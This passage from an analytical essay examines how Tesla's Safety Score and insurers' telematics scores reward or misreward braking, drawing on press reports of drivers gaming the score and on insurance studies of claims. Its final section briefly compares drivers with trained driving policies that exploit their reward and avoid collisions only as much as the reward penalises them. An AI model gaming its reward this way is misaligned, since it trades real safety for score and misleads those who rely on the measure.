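Drivers who often brake hard tend to crash more, probably because they follow too closely, look away from the road or approach junctions too fast. A driver who corrects these habits will brake hard less often and should crash less. In an emergency, though, a driver may have to brake hard to avoid a crash.

Suppose a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If we ignore reaction time, braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in 16 metres. A driver who keeps braking just under 0.3 g (about 2.9 m/s²) needs 33 metres and hits the child at about 31 km/h.

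The emergency stop takes 2.3 seconds. If the driver also braked gently for 100 seconds that day, the 2021 formula lowers the day's score from 100 to about 95. The formula has no term for a collision. The stop lowers the average over 30 similar days by less than 0.2 points, but a driver with only a week of scores would lose about 0.7, which mattered when Tesla was admitting drivers with perfect scores first.

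This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and more data would not remove it. The model can correctly predict that drivers who brake hard crash more often, yet its score can still mislead a driver about whether to brake hard at a particular stop. Qu and colleagues had to correct for the same association when they trained their risk critic.

Seat belts are a clearer example, because a belt protects people in a crash but does almost nothing to prevent one. In version 2.2, going without a belt raises predicted collisions by up to 44 percent, presumably because people who don't wear belts also take other risks. If such a driver starts wearing one and changes nothing else, the prediction falls by up to 30 percent, but the chance of a collision stays about the same. Raising the score this way does still make injuries less severe.

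The multipliers can also understate the effect of a real cause of collisions. In version 2.2, close following raises predicted collisions by 19 percent at the formula's cap, less than the 24 percent for one extra percentage point of hard braking. Drivers who follow closely often have to brake hard, so the braking term may account for much of the danger of close following. If so, a driver who keeps tailgating but avoids hard braking gets a better score than they should.

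Tesla has fixed some of these problems. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 count speeding, which the original left out, and ignore hard braking when a car with a recent enough computer detects a yellow traffic light. Tesla has refitted the formula several times on data from drivers who could see their scores, so its model now influences its own training data, as in performative prediction. The hard-braking multiplier has grown with each published refit, from 1.127 to 1.183, 1.236 and 1.259, whereas one would expect it to shrink if gaming had weakened the link between hard braking and crashes. This is only weak evidence against widespread gaming, because Tesla also changed the other inputs and the definition of hard braking between refits.

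### What drivers said they did

The evidence that drivers exploited the score is anecdotal. Soon after the launch, Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* reported one driver's claim that he was raising his score partly by refusing to brake for a cyclist who had ridden through a red light. He also described taking extra laps around the block before going home. He may have been exaggerating or joking, and the article includes no driving data to verify his account.

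Vice's later article *Tesla Drivers Say They Can Easily Cheat Tesla’s Safety Score* describes a driver who used the dilution trick. He drove around his neighbourhood, repeatedly accelerating quickly from stop signs and then braking very gently for as long as he could, until he had cancelled out one hard-braking incident. Other owners said they could erase a bad trip by restarting the car's console before the data reached Tesla. Because this tampers with the record, it would work against a perfect model too.

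InsideEVs' *Tesla Safety Score Needs Work* reports a test drive in which a driver filmed himself speeding, ignoring red lights and not signalling. He lost no points for these violations, though he did for how he braked, turned and followed other cars. The test shows a gap in the 2021 score, but it doesn't show that other drivers ran red lights because of it.

Testers at the magazine Consumer Reports kept exceeding the hard-braking limit in their own Tesla, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving*. Kelly Funkhouser, who led the testing, suggested that braking for pedestrians and cyclists should earn points. The magazine has also warned that customers of ordinary insurers might roll through stop signs to avoid hard-braking penalties, but it had not measured this.

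Other anecdotes are more favorable. A Tesla owner wrote in CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) that he found the score too sensitive but thought it had made him and other owners more careful.

*Understanding Usability and User Acceptance of Usage-Based Insurance from Users' View* (Quintero and Benenson, 2020) concludes from interviews that insurance based on monitored driving can provoke dangerous driving. But 17 of the 18 people interviewed had never had such a policy, so the interviews mostly record what people expect to happen and do not settle whether the insurance has this effect.

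### Accident claims under monitoring

Much better evidence comes from an American insurer that offered new customers a discount if they plugged a tracking device into their car for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the insurer's records from 22 states between 2012 and 2016. Monitoring was limited to a customer's first six-month policy period, so they could compare each driver's accident claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims afterwards. They subtracted the change over the same periods among drivers who were never monitored.

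Jin and Vasserman's main comparison covers 755,614 drivers. Monitored drivers made 23 percent fewer claims while the device was in use, or about nine fewer per 1,000 drivers in six months. They had the device for an average of only 142 days, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30 percent. After monitoring ended, claims in the two groups followed the same trend, which makes it less likely that the groups were already changing at different rates.

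Jin and Vasserman measured crashes, not the events that the device recorded. They focused on liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people, because drivers are less free to leave such accidents unreported. Their result covers only people who volunteered, and those who refused may be less willing or able to change how they drive.

The insurer's score also still predicted claims, even though drivers had been trying to improve it. In the first six months after monitoring, drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average had 29 percent more claims. If most drivers had raised their scores without reducing their risk, the scores should have predicted later claims much less well. The score may have remained predictive because the insurer told customers which behaviours counted but kept the exact formula secret.

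### Hard braking without crash data

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) provides evidence on hard braking itself from a similar programme. It studied new customers of an insurer in 15 states, of whom 40,527 agreed to monitoring. The device beeped at every hard brake, and customers could earn a permanent discount of up to 25 percent. Over 26 weeks, daily hard braking fell by 21 percent and the average driving score rose from 62 to 68, while mileage did not fall.

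About 35 percent of the customers left the programme early, including many who often braked hard, and their departure alone would lower the average amount of hard braking. But hard braking also fell when the researchers compared each driver only with their own first week. Scores improved more in states with higher premiums, where the same percentage discount is worth more money, so the financial reward probably had some effect in addition to the beeps.

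The study has no crash data and no unmonitored drivers for comparison. Hard braking could have fallen because drivers left more room, or because they hesitated to brake when they should have. Jin and Vasserman found that a similar programme that also penalised harsh braking reduced claims, which makes the first explanation more likely. However, neither study measured both hard braking and crashes in the same drivers. The protocol for the Australian *FEEDBACK trial* includes both, with police-reported crashes as the main outcome and driving scores and harsh braking as separate outcomes.

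A reward can also change the behaviour it pays for without changing others. In the randomised trial *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, drivers who received both feedback and payments used handheld phones for 38 to 56 fewer seconds per hour of driving than the control group. Their hard braking did not clearly change, and after the payments stopped, their phone use no longer clearly differed from the control group's. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (2023) describes another study, in which speeding fell while drivers were paid to avoid it and rose again afterwards.

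Crashes therefore fell in at least one large programme, and measured events fell in another. Neither result applies directly to Tesla's score, because both insurers kept their formulas secret, whereas Tesla's customers can look up exactly how much each event lowers their score.

### Why people exploit a score less than a policy does

A driver can test far fewer behaviors than a training algorithm. CARE-Drive's training scored millions of trajectories, while a Tesla driver gets one final score a day and might need weeks to notice that a small change in braking helps. Unlike the algorithm, though, a driver can read the published definition, work out the dilution trick from it without trial and error, and post the trick online.

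Drivers also care about things that aren't in the score, above all not crashing, so a person who gets a bad score for an emergency stop will probably brake just as hard the next time. A policy avoids collisions only as strongly as its reward penalizes them, and Knox and colleagues found that this penalty is often far too small.

Fear of crashing does less to prevent small increases in risk. The monitored customers in Soleymanian and colleagues' study paid about $112 a month before the discount, so the average discount of 12 percent saved them about $160 a year. If a crash would cost a driver $20,000, that saving would cover the expected cost of up to 0.8 percentage points of extra crash risk a year. Few people would notice a change that small in their own driving. A driver's fear for their own safety also does less to protect a cyclist, who would suffer most of the injury if the driver braked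 too late.
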